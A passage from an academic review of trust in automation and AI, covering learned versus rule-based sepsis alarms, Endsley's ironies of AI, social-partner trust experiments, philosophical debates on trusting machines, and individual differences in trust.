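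The written rule's accuracy at finding sepsis would also vary with the definition of sepsis. People who argue that learning from data makes systems harder to trust sometimes overlook this when they contrast the two kinds of system. But even without test results, a hospital knows that the written rule detects two abnormal signs. The learned alarm detects whatever in the records tended to go with the label during training.

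Reliability depends on how closely new cases resemble old ones. Each alarm always gives the same output for the same inputs, but engineers can foresee problems more easily with the written rule. If nurses start recording their assessments in a new way, anyone can see that the written rule is unaffected, because it does not use them. The learned alarm does use them, and its developers cannot easily say how much the change will matter. Dutta and colleagues checked performance week by week and found no decline, though their study lasted less than six months.

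Performance also varies from place to place. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated the threshold score each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Each health system had adapted the model to its own past patients, and a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score means.

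Reading the code is no longer enough to predict the alarm's behaviour. Someone who reads the code for the written rule knows what the alarm will do. The code for a learned alarm only works through the trees and adds up the results, and the same code could run a model that predicts missed appointments. The learned alarm's behaviour depends on its parameters, and even if a hospital published all of them, a doctor still could not predict a patient's score without a computer.

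The learned alarm is also harder to explain. With the written rule, the two abnormal signs are the reason for the alert. To explain the learned alarm's score, someone has to apply another method, such as changing the inputs one at a time to see how the score moves. This after-the-fact explanation of the model can be wrong even when the score is right.

Lockey and colleagues point out that professionals such as doctors must explain and answer for an AI system's output, while the people subject to its decisions need to understand those decisions well enough to give meaningful consent. A doctor can tell a patient which two signs led to a blood test, but with the learned alarm, the doctor may know only that the score was high.

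### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, treats AI as a form of automation and then argues that learning adds problems of its own. The title refers to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Endsley thinks Bainbridge's warnings still apply, and adds five ironies:

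1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. As AI becomes more intelligent and adaptive, people understand it less.
3. As it becomes more capable, people get worse at compensating for its weaknesses.
4. Greater intelligence also makes AI more obscure, so people find it harder to see its limits and biases and to know when to use it.
5. The more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far it deserves trust.

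The second and fourth ironies depend most on learning. A learned system has no visible rules, and even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it uses. Users have to learn from experience how it behaves, and what they learn goes out of date if the system changes. Biases from the training data are hidden in the same way. An alarm trained mostly on patients from large teaching hospitals might do worse in a small rural one without the developers or the nurses knowing. Endsley adds that people tend to start from such a system's recommendation and then look for information that fits it, so their judgment is not independent of the system.

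The third irony is more about capability than about learning. People can make up for an unreliable machine by paying more attention when they sense they have lost track of what is happening. Endsley argues that they are poor at sensing this, and that automation makes them worse at it by taking them out of the work. A very capable autopilot whose rules were all written by people would have the same effect. Endsley says the problem exists with all automation but expects it to be worse with AI, partly because AI can handle more situations and partly because it is opaque.

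The first irony is now dated. Endsley wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase information in its database and predict likely words, but language models have become far more capable since. This progress does not weaken the other four ironies. If Endsley is right about them, the problems they describe become more serious as AI improves.

### Learned, opaque and changing systems

Endsley's second irony concerns systems that are learned from data, opaque and changing, but these three properties need not occur together. A system is opaque if people cannot work out its behaviour by reading it, and changing if it keeps learning after release.

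Some learned systems are easy to read. Logistic regression, the type of model behind version 1 of Epic's alarm, multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results:

ln(odds of sepsis) = b₀ + b₁ × heart rate + b₂ × temperature + …

If training sets b₁ at 0.03, an extra 20 beats a minute add 0.6 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 1.8, whatever the patient's other values are. A small decision tree is even easier to understand. Training might produce a tree that sounds the alarm if the heart rate is above 90 and the temperature is above 38 degrees, a rule a doctor could have written.

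Lockey and colleagues report that the models that perform best tend to be the hardest to explain. But choosing a more readable model can mean losing almost no accuracy or a great deal, depending on the model. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* (2026) compares seven models on patients whose bowels had stopped moving normally. On the same measure that Dutta and colleagues used, a neural network scored 0.700 and a logistic regression, which is readable, scored 0.687. The uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the gap between them. A single decision tree, also readable, scored only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

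Opacity can also come from secrecy. Cabiddu and colleagues note that companies usually keep the workings of their algorithms to themselves. A company can do this with a logistic regression or a written rule as easily as with a neural network, and outsiders will know just as little about how it works. Long programs with written rules can also baffle their users, as flight management systems did.

Many learned systems do not change after release. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Mass General Brigham's alarm was static throughout the study. Engineers can test a static system before release and test each new version. They cannot approve every version of a system that adapts in use, so they would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA regards this as a matter for research.

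Endsley's worry about constantly changing systems applies to few medical devices so far. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI medical devices on the US market were "locked", so their algorithms could not change over time. The US Food and Drug Administration judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Manufacturers can now ask the agency to approve a plan for certain changes in advance, but only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). Even a device with a plan may not learn in use, because the plan can cover ordinary updates.

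The table shows which parts of the argument apply to each kind of system.

| Kind of system | Do engineers depend mainly on test cases to learn what it does? | Does reading it leave its behaviour unclear? | Do explanations need a separate method? | Can it change in use after testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written rule, such as the SIRS alarm | No | No | No | No |
| Long written program, such as a flight management system | Partly | For pilots, yes; for engineers, less so | For pilots, often | No |
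| Small learned tree or regression, frozen | No | No | No | No |
| Large learned model, frozen, such as version 2 of Epic's alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large learned model that continues to learn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same answers apply to the small learned model as to the short written rule, except that no designer chose the model's limits for a reason. If a doctor asks why the limit is 90, the only answer is that 90 fitted the past patients best. Apart from this difference, the argument applies to large learned models. Learning matters mainly because it lets developers build systems that nobody could have written by hand and nobody can read.

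### Language models

Language models are large, opaque and learned from data. Their developers fit billions of parameters to predict the next piece of text, then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. The parameters usually stay fixed between releases, but a provider can put a new model behind the same name, so the behaviour may change without users choosing to update. Most chatbots also pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness comes from how providers run the model. Learning does not require it, and Epic's alarm, which is also learned from data, does not have it.

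A greater difference is that nobody listed a language model's tasks in advance. The sepsis alarm only checks patients for sepsis, so a hospital can test it on a sample of patients and count how often it is right. A chatbot's users may want a diagnosis, a poem or tax advice, and there is no complete set of cases from which to draw a fair sample. The FAA expects developers of a learned system to consider all the operating conditions it will meet during its life, but nobody could list them all for a general-purpose chatbot. If a hospital used a language model only to search doctors' notes for signs of sepsis, it could test the model in much the same way as the alarm.

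Endsley's fifth irony is about how language models present their answers. People usually judge information by its source, how recent it is, and whether other data conflict with it. Endsley argues that a chatbot's fluent, confident prose removes these cues, and that one answer may mix accurate and inaccurate parts from many sources. Many chatbots now link to their sources, which restores one cue for users who follow the links. The sepsis alarm, by contrast, gives a numerical score that a hospital can compare with the outcomes of earlier patients who had the same score.

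Spreadsheets, like language models, have an open-ended range of uses, including budgets, experiments and wedding plans that their designers never foresaw. But the designers specified what each spreadsheet function does, so a user who knows how the sum function works can rely on it in any of these tasks. A language model has no list of specified functions, so good results on one task are weaker evidence that it will do well on the next.

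## The case that people trust AI as they trust a social partner

In both earlier views, users try to judge how good a machine is, and the views differ on how hard this becomes when the machine has learned from data. According to the social view, users also want to know what an AI intends and whether it is being honest, as they would with a stranger. A sepsis alarm hardly raises these questions, but a chatbot that apologises and offers sympathy may. If people judge AI this way, they bring to it habits and needs they developed with other people.

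### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran experiments in which people seemed to treat ordinary computers as social partners. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed these experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly" apply social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes. Participants did this even when they denied that a computer deserved such treatment. Researchers call this theory "computers are social actors", or CASA.

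*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes one of the central experiments, which Nass and colleagues published in 1994. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one. People tend to treat human interviewers the same way, judging their work more kindly when the interviewer is the one asking.

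Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves attributed this to evolution. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that gives social cues. If they are right, the response should occur in everyone, and experience with computers should not weaken it.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and found no difference: both groups gave an average score of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, and that they will eventually stop doing so with chatbots too. The experiment did not include a newer technology, so it could not test this explanation. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and been polite on both. The original study had only ten people in each group, so its large difference may have been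 partly due to chance.

Chatbots could still produce the effect. The experimenters in 1994 deliberately avoided language that suggested a self or emotions, so their computer called itself "this computer". Chatbots use such language constantly. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives this, along with the novelty of chatbots, as a reason to expect social responses to them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that people may also gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. Their responses would then still be social, but not copied from human relationships.

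Studies of people who talk to a chatbot over a longer period have had mixed results. Heyselaar cites one in which participants talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable, and the relationship less intimate, with each conversation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites interviews in which people's trust in a chatbot, and their willingness to confide in it, grew over time. People who choose a companion chatbot and keep using it probably differ from people whom a researcher asks to talk to one.

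Even a solid politeness effect would not be evidence of trust, because people are polite to strangers they would not lend money to. To support the social view, researchers have to show that people's trust in AI depends on the same qualities as their trust in each other.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Everett and colleagues argue that people trust AI as they trust a social partner. They distinguish performance trust, which is trust in a system's reliability and ability, from moral trust, which is trust that it is ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a machine that has no morals, as long as they judge it as if it had them.

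Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, judgments of performance and morality were both associated with overall trust across 20 AI systems, but performance was the better indicator for Google Maps and morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones. Kaplan and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for algorithms and automated vehicles.

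Supporters of the continuity view can answer that research on automation always had a moral side. Lee and See included purpose among the bases of trust. A widely used 2000 questionnaire about automated systems in general already included questions about whether a system was deceptive and had integrity.

But a milk pump's purpose is the one its designers gave it. One questionnaire that uses Lee and See's three bases of trust measures purpose with items such as whether the system is "programmed specifically to complete this task", which has little to do with good intentions. With a chatbot, people may attribute intentions to the machine itself. Everett and colleagues think sincerity in particular has become more important, because chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

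If people judge machines as they judge each other, they will make the same mistakes. People form impressions of a stranger's competence and morality from very little information, and irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. The milk-plant operators could watch the flow of milk, which was direct evidence of how well the pump worked. A chatbot's friendly tone could make its answer seem more honest, even though the tone is no evidence that the answer is true.

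People's motives also affect how they judge and use AI. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to call an AI's unfair decision unjust if they gained from it. In another study, people cheated more in a dice game when they could delegate the reporting to an opaque algorithm. Someone may choose an AI system because it lacks scruples, much as a defendant may prefer a ruthless lawyer. Some of this is better described as reliance than as trust, since a person can use a machine to avoid blame without thinking highly of it.

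### An experiment on warmth

In psychology, warmth is the impression that someone means well, and competence is the impression that they can carry out their intentions. The survey of Chinese adults linked warmth to trust but could not show that one caused the other. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) used an experiment with 400 US residents to test whether warmth affects trust.

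Each participant played one round of a trust game. The participant had 10 tokens and could send any number of them to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player then decided how much to give back. A participant who sends x tokens and gets back a share r of the tripled amount ends with

10 − x + 3rx

so sending tokens pays only if r is more than one third. The number sent is a measure of trusting behaviour, because the participant cannot force the other player to return anything.

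Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player, which varied in three ways. The player was either a human or an AI agent, either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and rated either 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10 for skill in the game. The table shows the average number of tokens sent.

| Other player | Described as warm | Described as not warm | Drop |
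|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 | 1.46 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 | 2.85 |

Participants trusted a warm AI agent as much as a warm human. They trusted a human without warmth less, and an AI agent without warmth much less. Skill mattered less than warmth. Participants sent 5.56 tokens to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones, and this effect did not differ reliably between humans and AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had instead predicted that warmth would matter more for humans and competence more for AI. They suggest that people are especially afraid of AI that pursues its own goals.

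The result supports the social view, but the game makes warmth matter more than competence. A player who wants what is best for you will probably return the money, so even a self-interested participant should send more to that player. Skill is a poor guide to whether the money will come back, and a skilled opponent might be better at keeping it. This doesn't explain why coldness counted more against the AI agent than against a human. Perhaps participants expected a selfish human, but not a machine, to feel some shame about keeping everything. That would still be a judgment about character, but one that treats machines differently from people.

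The stakes were also tiny, since each token was worth one penny. The extra drop for AI agents was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Human-likeness is a different matter

The evidence that making AI more human-like increases trust is weaker, although this may seem to follow if people trust AI as they trust a social partner.

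Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested product descriptions on 954 participants. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and described each product in both human-like and plain language. The human-like versions presented the system as thinking ("decide"), acting independently ("choose"), being biological ("neurons") or communicating ("tell"). Each participant saw one product of a pair in human-like language and the other in plain language, then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which would give better output for its users.

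Overall, the language made no reliable difference. When participants chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. They also picked it 51% of the time when they judged which product would give better output.

There were exceptions. Participants preferred human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants when choosing for themselves. Of two competing legal products, they preferred the plain description of Judy and the human-like description of JurisDecide. Age was the only personal characteristic significantly associated with preference, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 favoured human-like descriptions. With so many comparisons, some differences would appear by chance, but the preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants is somewhat more credible because it appeared in both of the study's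 rounds.

Participants' comments suggest that they had other reasons for their choices. Some distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm. Others preferred a product because they assumed a human controlled it, even when the description did not mention one.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that appeared beside a Reddit discussion. They randomly assigned 270 US users to see an assistant with either one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), with or without a short explanation of its output. Participants then rated how intelligent and person-like the assistant seemed, as well as its ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model.

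Participants noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation reliably changed any other rating. However, the ratings were related to each other. Mao and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations each trust rating rose for each standard deviation increase in perceived intelligence or person-likeness, holding the other constant.

| Rating of the assistant | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
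|---|---|---|---|
| Seems intelligent | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Seems like a person | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Only the 0.02 and 0.07 could easily be due to chance. People who saw the assistant as more person-like were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, but no more likely to think it competent or principled. The social view predicts this kind of pattern. But the experimenters did not vary how person-like the assistant was, and participants gave all the ratings in one survey, so the direction of influence is unknown. Someone who already thinks the assistant means well may describe it as more like a person. Most participants did not see the assistant as a person, and their average rating of how person-like it was came to 2.6 out of 7.

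Samson and Zaleskiewicz found a large effect of warmth, and Inie and colleagues found no overall effect of human-like language. These results are compatible because warmth and human-likeness are different things, since a person can have bad intentions. Samson and Zaleskiewicz told participants what the other player wanted, whereas Inie and colleagues changed the vocabulary of an advertisement and gave no information about whose interests the product served. The social view is most plausible as a claim that people look for good intentions, and that human features matter only when people take them as signs of those intentions. The experiments also differ in too many other ways to compare directly, since one used money and a supposed opponent, and the other used brief descriptions of fictional products.

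People evidently have social expectations of AI, but these differ from the ones they have of each other. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants, who rated how socially appropriate it was for a person, or a language model acting for a person, to take various actions in economic games. Participants objected more to unreasonable offers from a language model, including offers that were very generous to the other player. They also found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if it came from a language model. But they considered it just as appropriate for a model as for a person to reject an offer on someone's behalf.

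### Loneliness, attachment and the User-in-Context framework

If users judge a chatbot's sincerity and goodwill, their trust in it should depend partly on personal traits that have little effect on trust in a thermostat. This would count against Afroogh and colleagues' claim that human-based factors carry over from other automation to AI.

Loneliness is the clearest candidate for a factor that leads people to trust AI as they trust a social partner. According to a well-known theory of anthropomorphism, people are more likely to see human qualities in objects and animals when they lack contact with other people. Fabes and colleagues cite a study in which lonelier people reported more trust in chatbots and stronger emotional connections with them. They also cite a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt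 more socially attracted to it, became more dependent on it.

Attachment style, the way a person typically forms close relationships, is another factor. Distressed and isolated users of the companion chatbot Replika could become attached to it if it gave them emotional support. Yet Everett and colleagues report that people with high attachment anxiety, who tend to worry that others will abandon them, trust various AI systems less. People may turn to a chatbot because they need closeness but be wary of it because they fear rejection. A wish for agreement could also matter, since a preprint suggests that people see flattering AI as more intelligent and more moral.

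Most of this evidence is correlational, and heavy use of a chatbot might make people lonelier. It also lacks the most important comparison, between AI and older automation. To show that loneliness works differently for AI, researchers would have to measure how loneliness relates to trust in a chatbot and in an older kind of automation, preferably in the same people.

Fabes and colleagues argue that models of trust in automation cannot fully explain how people respond to chatbots. Those models deal with machines with limited tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure, whereas a chatbot's conversations are open-ended and its behaviour can change in response to the user. Their User-in-Context framework adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of child development, which places a child within widening circles of family, school and culture. The framework instead puts the user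 and the chatbot together at the centre. The table compares the framework's layers with the three groups of factors.

| Layer | Examples | Nearest of the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inner core | The user's attachment style and experience; the chatbot's memory of the user | Human-based and technology-based together |
| Microsystem | Text or voice; private or shared use; the user's goals | Mostly context-based |
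| Mesosystem | Habits that users carry between home, work and school | Context-based |
| Exosystem | Subscription prices, content rules, unannounced model updates | Context-based and technology-based |
| Macrosystem | Culture, media stories about AI, professional norms | Human-based and context-based |
| Chronosystem | Length of the relationship, surprises, breaches of trust | All three |

The inner core most challenges the division into human, context and technology factors. Many chatbots store information from earlier conversations and use it in later ones, so a user's past behaviour partly shapes the chatbot. Fabes and colleagues point out that the chatbot a user responds to at interaction 500 is different from the one at interaction 10. In the study of adaptive cruise control, by contrast, the system stayed the same while the drivers' trust changed. To separate the user's effect from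 the chatbot's, an experimenter would have to switch off the chatbot's memory, which would make it a different product.

This kind of change does not require further training. A provider's software can save notes about a user and give them to the model later, so a system with frozen parameters may still behave differently with each person.

The framework sets out possible influences, but Fabes and colleagues do not test it. They describe the boundaries between its layers as fuzzy. It also has room for almost any influence, so no result would count against it. It is useful as a guide to which influences to study.

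The social view and the learned-systems view single out different systems. The computer tutor of 1994 followed a fixed script, yet students were polite to it. The second version of Epic's sepsis alarm is a large learned model, but it only produces a score, and a nurse's loneliness is unlikely to affect trust in it. If the social view is right, the human-based factors change mainly for systems that talk, and perhaps for those that make moral decisions, such as weapons. Learning would then matter indirectly, because it has made fluent conversation possible.

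### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Philosophers who say that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, often start from Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. Suppose a commuter leaves for work whenever a neighbour walks past with a dog. If the neighbour oversleeps, the commuter may be late and annoyed, but has no reason to feel betrayed. If the neighbour had promised to knock on the door and then overslept, the commuter could reasonably feel betrayed, because the commuter would have been trusting the neighbour and not just relying on the neighbour's routine.

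*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI, in response to European Commission experts who wanted AI itself to be trustworthy. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. The affective account adds that they act out of goodwill towards you, and the normative account adds that they act because they ought to. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible, so it can satisfy only the rational account. Ryan says that account describes reliance rather than trust, because it ignores motives.

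Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medicine and warns that if patients have to rely on AI systems for medical decisions, relationships in the clinic may lose some of their trust.

Others reply that trust has more than one form. According to *Caveat usor* (2023), trusting something can mean no longer questioning whether it is doing its job, and people can take this attitude to a machine. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents does not support Hatherley's conclusion. Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, think trust changes when one side has no intentions but is still possible. They draw on earlier work that replaces benevolence with helpfulness, competence with functionality and integrity with reliability.

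Everett and colleagues' reply, that the psychological question remains open, applies to all these positions. Ryan's argument even depends on a psychological claim much like theirs, that people tend to see AI as human. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people may have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan does not deny that this happens, but calls it misplaced trust, which can deceive people about what AI is and let companies avoid responsibility. The philosophical objection therefore does not refute the social view as a description of users.

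Moral trust in AI, however, is hard to calibrate. Performance trust can match a system's performance, at least in principle. If Ryan is right that a machine cannot have goodwill, any moral trust in the machine is too much, because there is no goodwill for it to match. Questions about good intentions would then be about the company that built and runs the system. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, predicts that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are really services, and that the companies behind them will exploit the confusion.

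## Whether differences between people matter in the same way for AI

Supporters of the continuity and learned-systems views expect people to bring the same traits to AI that they brought to earlier machines. On the social view, trust in AI should also depend on how a person relates to other people. Someone who readily trusts either machines or strangers may therefore readily trust AI.

### Readiness to trust people and machines

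By "propensity to trust", Mayer and colleagues meant a person's readiness to trust other people. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (Scholz, Kraus and Miller, 2024) examined how closely this is related to readiness to trust technology. In an online study, 669 people responded to 47 statements about competence, goodwill, integrity and the habit of trusting by default. Each statement had one version about humans and one about automated technological systems.

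The two kinds of readiness correlated at 0.45, which means they shared about 20% of their variation. Correcting for measurement error raised this figure. The matching statements may also have raised it, since people who tend to agree with whatever they read will agree with both versions. The researchers reversed some statements to limit this effect.

Scholz and colleagues regard readiness to trust technology as a narrower form of readiness to trust people, and think that experience with technology then changes it. When participants watched videos of two robots, their readiness to trust technology predicted how trustworthy they found the robots, and whether they would use them, better than their readiness to trust people did. Participants thought that about a third of the statements on technology's goodwill and integrity could not properly be answered, yet their answers to these followed the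 same pattern as the rest. People may judge a machine's character even when they think it makes no sense to do so.

Four other studies looked at trust in AI in particular:

- Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked adults in China and the United States how much they trusted various groups of people, "embodied" AI such as robots, and "disembodied" AI such as chatbots.
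- McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had each participant read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app.
- Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, compared questionnaire answers about people with answers about products that contain AI.
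- Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, measured trust in people one does not know, with statements such as "You can't trust strangers anymore".

| Study | Participants | Link between trust in people and trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 289 in China, 288 in the US | r 0.15 to 0.31 in China, 0.17 to 0.24 in the US |
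| McGrath and colleagues | 270 in the US | r 0.02 to 0.15, not significant |
| Montag and colleagues | 90 | No association |
| Michel and Siegrist | 923 in Switzerland | Weakly negative |

The two studies that found no link were too small to rule out a weak one. McGrath and colleagues divided their participants into six groups of about 45. In a group that size, a correlation must be about 0.3 or more to be statistically significant. All six correlations were positive, and the largest was 0.27. Overall, the evidence suggests a weak link that may not always be positive.

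Readiness to trust machines predicts trust in AI much better, at least when the AI works. In half of the descriptions used by McGrath and colleagues, the system had performed well the last time, and in the other half it had performed badly. Among people who read about a good performance, the correlation between readiness to trust machines and trust in the system was 0.67 for the car, 0.53 for the medical app and 0.41 for the virtual assistant. Among those who read about a bad one, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. A favourable attitude to machines apparently matters until people have a reason to doubt the machine. This fits the continuity view, although people who answered questions about "machines" in 2023 may already have been thinking of AI.

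Surveys can make users' dispositions look more important than they are when respondents are all thinking of systems that work reasonably well, because those respondents will differ mainly in their dispositions. *Trust in AI Revisited*, a replication with 97 employees of a Swiss bank, found that performance did not significantly predict trust in AI, and suggests that users' dispositions may be more decisive. But in the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, the difference between good and bad performance changed trust by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect.

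Readiness to trust machines may not be a single trait. *Trust in the Danger Zone* compared several questionnaires about people's expectations of robots and attitudes to them. The correlations between questionnaires were mostly weak, and the scores could not be reduced to one general trust factor. Whether researchers find that this readiness carries over to AI may therefore depend on which questionnaire they use.

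### Distrust of people as a reason to choose AI

Michel and Siegrist found, as they had predicted, that people who trusted others more tended to trust AI less. AI can replace human decision-makers, and people who trust others have less reason to want a replacement, while people who expect others to be biased or unreliable may see AI as an improvement. But people who had more trust in the authorities that regulate AI and the companies that provide it also tended to trust AI more. Someone can be wary of strangers and still trust institutions, so a general question about "trust in people" may not measure the kind of trust that matters for AI.

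Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, make the stronger claim that people who distrust others transfer their trust to AI, which they call "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time, mostly for factual questions. The students had also rated how much they trusted each kind of guide, and machine-learning models used these ratings and other personal details to predict who would choose AI. In the three situations analysed, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

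However, the students had to choose one of the options, so some of the choices of a student who distrusts adults will go to AI instead, even if the student trusts AI no more than other students do. The models were also weak predictors, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations on the measure used for the sepsis alarms, where guessing scores 0.5. They did better at predicting which students belonged to the group that chose AI most often, scoring 0.74. The study can show that students in this small sample who distrusted people more tended to choose AI over them, but not that this distrust caused them to trust AI. Researchers could test this by lowering people's trust in a human adviser and seeing whether their trust in AI rises.

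The positive correlations that Zhang and colleagues found don't necessarily contradict this. They asked people to rate each target separately, and a trusting person may give everyone a high rating. Someone who must choose between a doctor and a chatbot has to compare the two, and may choose the chatbot because they distrust the doctor, even if they have little trust in the chatbot.

### Personality

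Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Agreeable people have fairly often reported more trust in AI, and neurotic people less, but many studies have found no relationship.

Results can conflict even among studies of the same technology. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study in which people high in openness trusted automated driving less, monitored it more and took over from it earlier. Another study found no relationship with openness, but found that extraverted and agreeable people trusted other people more, which was associated with more trust in automated driving. Neurotic people were less interested in technology, which was associated with less trust. If this is right, personality affects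 trust in AI mostly through general attitudes to people and technology, and each step weakens the effect.

Scholz and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agreeable and extraverted people were more willing to trust both humans and technology, but these social traits were more strongly linked to trust in humans. A trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty was linked only to trust in humans, and interest in technology was linked only to trust in technology.

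*The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) used a card game to test whether personality was related to trust in advice. In each of ten rounds, players saw four cards and guessed whether a hidden fifth card was higher or lower than the fourth. Some of the 171 adults received no advice, some were told their advice came from earlier players, and the rest were told it came from an AI. All the advice was random. None of the Big Five traits correlated with how often players followed the advice, how quickly they answered or how much they said they trusted the advice.

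The study also measured locus of control, or how far people believe their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Sharan and Romano conclude that people who felt more in control followed advice less, whether it came from humans or AI. But the result had a p-value of 0.083, above the usual limit of 0.05, and locus of control explained only about 3% of the variation.

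This game was a poor test of whether personality matters. Participants agreed with the random advice in 4.8 rounds out of ten on average, close to the five expected if they had ignored it, and agreement varied between players no more than it would if everyone had tossed coins. Most players may have ignored the advice, in which case no personality trait could have predicted who followed it. The lack of correlations is therefore only weak evidence that personality doesn't matter. It is also not evidence that personality matters equally for humans and AI, because the main analyses combined the two groups who received advice.

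### Age and gender

Age and gender make little difference on average. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, age, gender and education together explained 0.1% of the variation in willingness to use the self-driving car, 1% for the virtual assistant and 3% for the medical app. None of these figures was statistically significant.

Differences between people can be small on average but larger for some tasks. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 335 people about tasks ranging from recommending films to suggesting medical treatment. Older participants were more sceptical of AI in medicine. Age was also weakly associated with confidence in AI's ability to recall information (0.158, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Differences between men and women were smaller.

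The researchers recruited participants through universities and their own social networks, so the older participants may not have been typical of their age group. They also tested at least eight tasks against four personal characteristics. With 32 tests, one or two results would fall below the 0.05 limit by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. Age may also stand in for other differences, such as how much practice people have had with technology or how often they need a doctor.

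### What people know and what they think they know

Knowledge seems to both raise and lower trust in AI, partly because researchers measure two different things. Self-rated knowledge is how much people say they know, or how capable they feel. Tested knowledge is how many questions they answer correctly, for instance about how a language model produces text. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may rate their knowledge highly but answer few of these questions correctly.

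People who think they know AI well, or that they could learn to use it, tend to trust it more. Alasmari and colleagues found this for self-rated familiarity with AI. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,259 regular users of technology such as chatbots, smart watches or robot vacuum cleaners. Participants who were more confident that they could learn to use new AI technologies trusted AI more in nine of the twelve countries, but not in Finland, Ireland or Japan. The association was small. Where it was significant, one standard deviation more confidence went with 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations more trust, after adjusting for attitudes to AI and other factors.

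Cvetkovic and colleagues asked about confidence in using a machine, whereas the milk plant operators who used the automation less were confident that they could do the job without it. The two findings therefore need not conflict. An accountant could have both kinds of confidence, and they would then have opposite effects.

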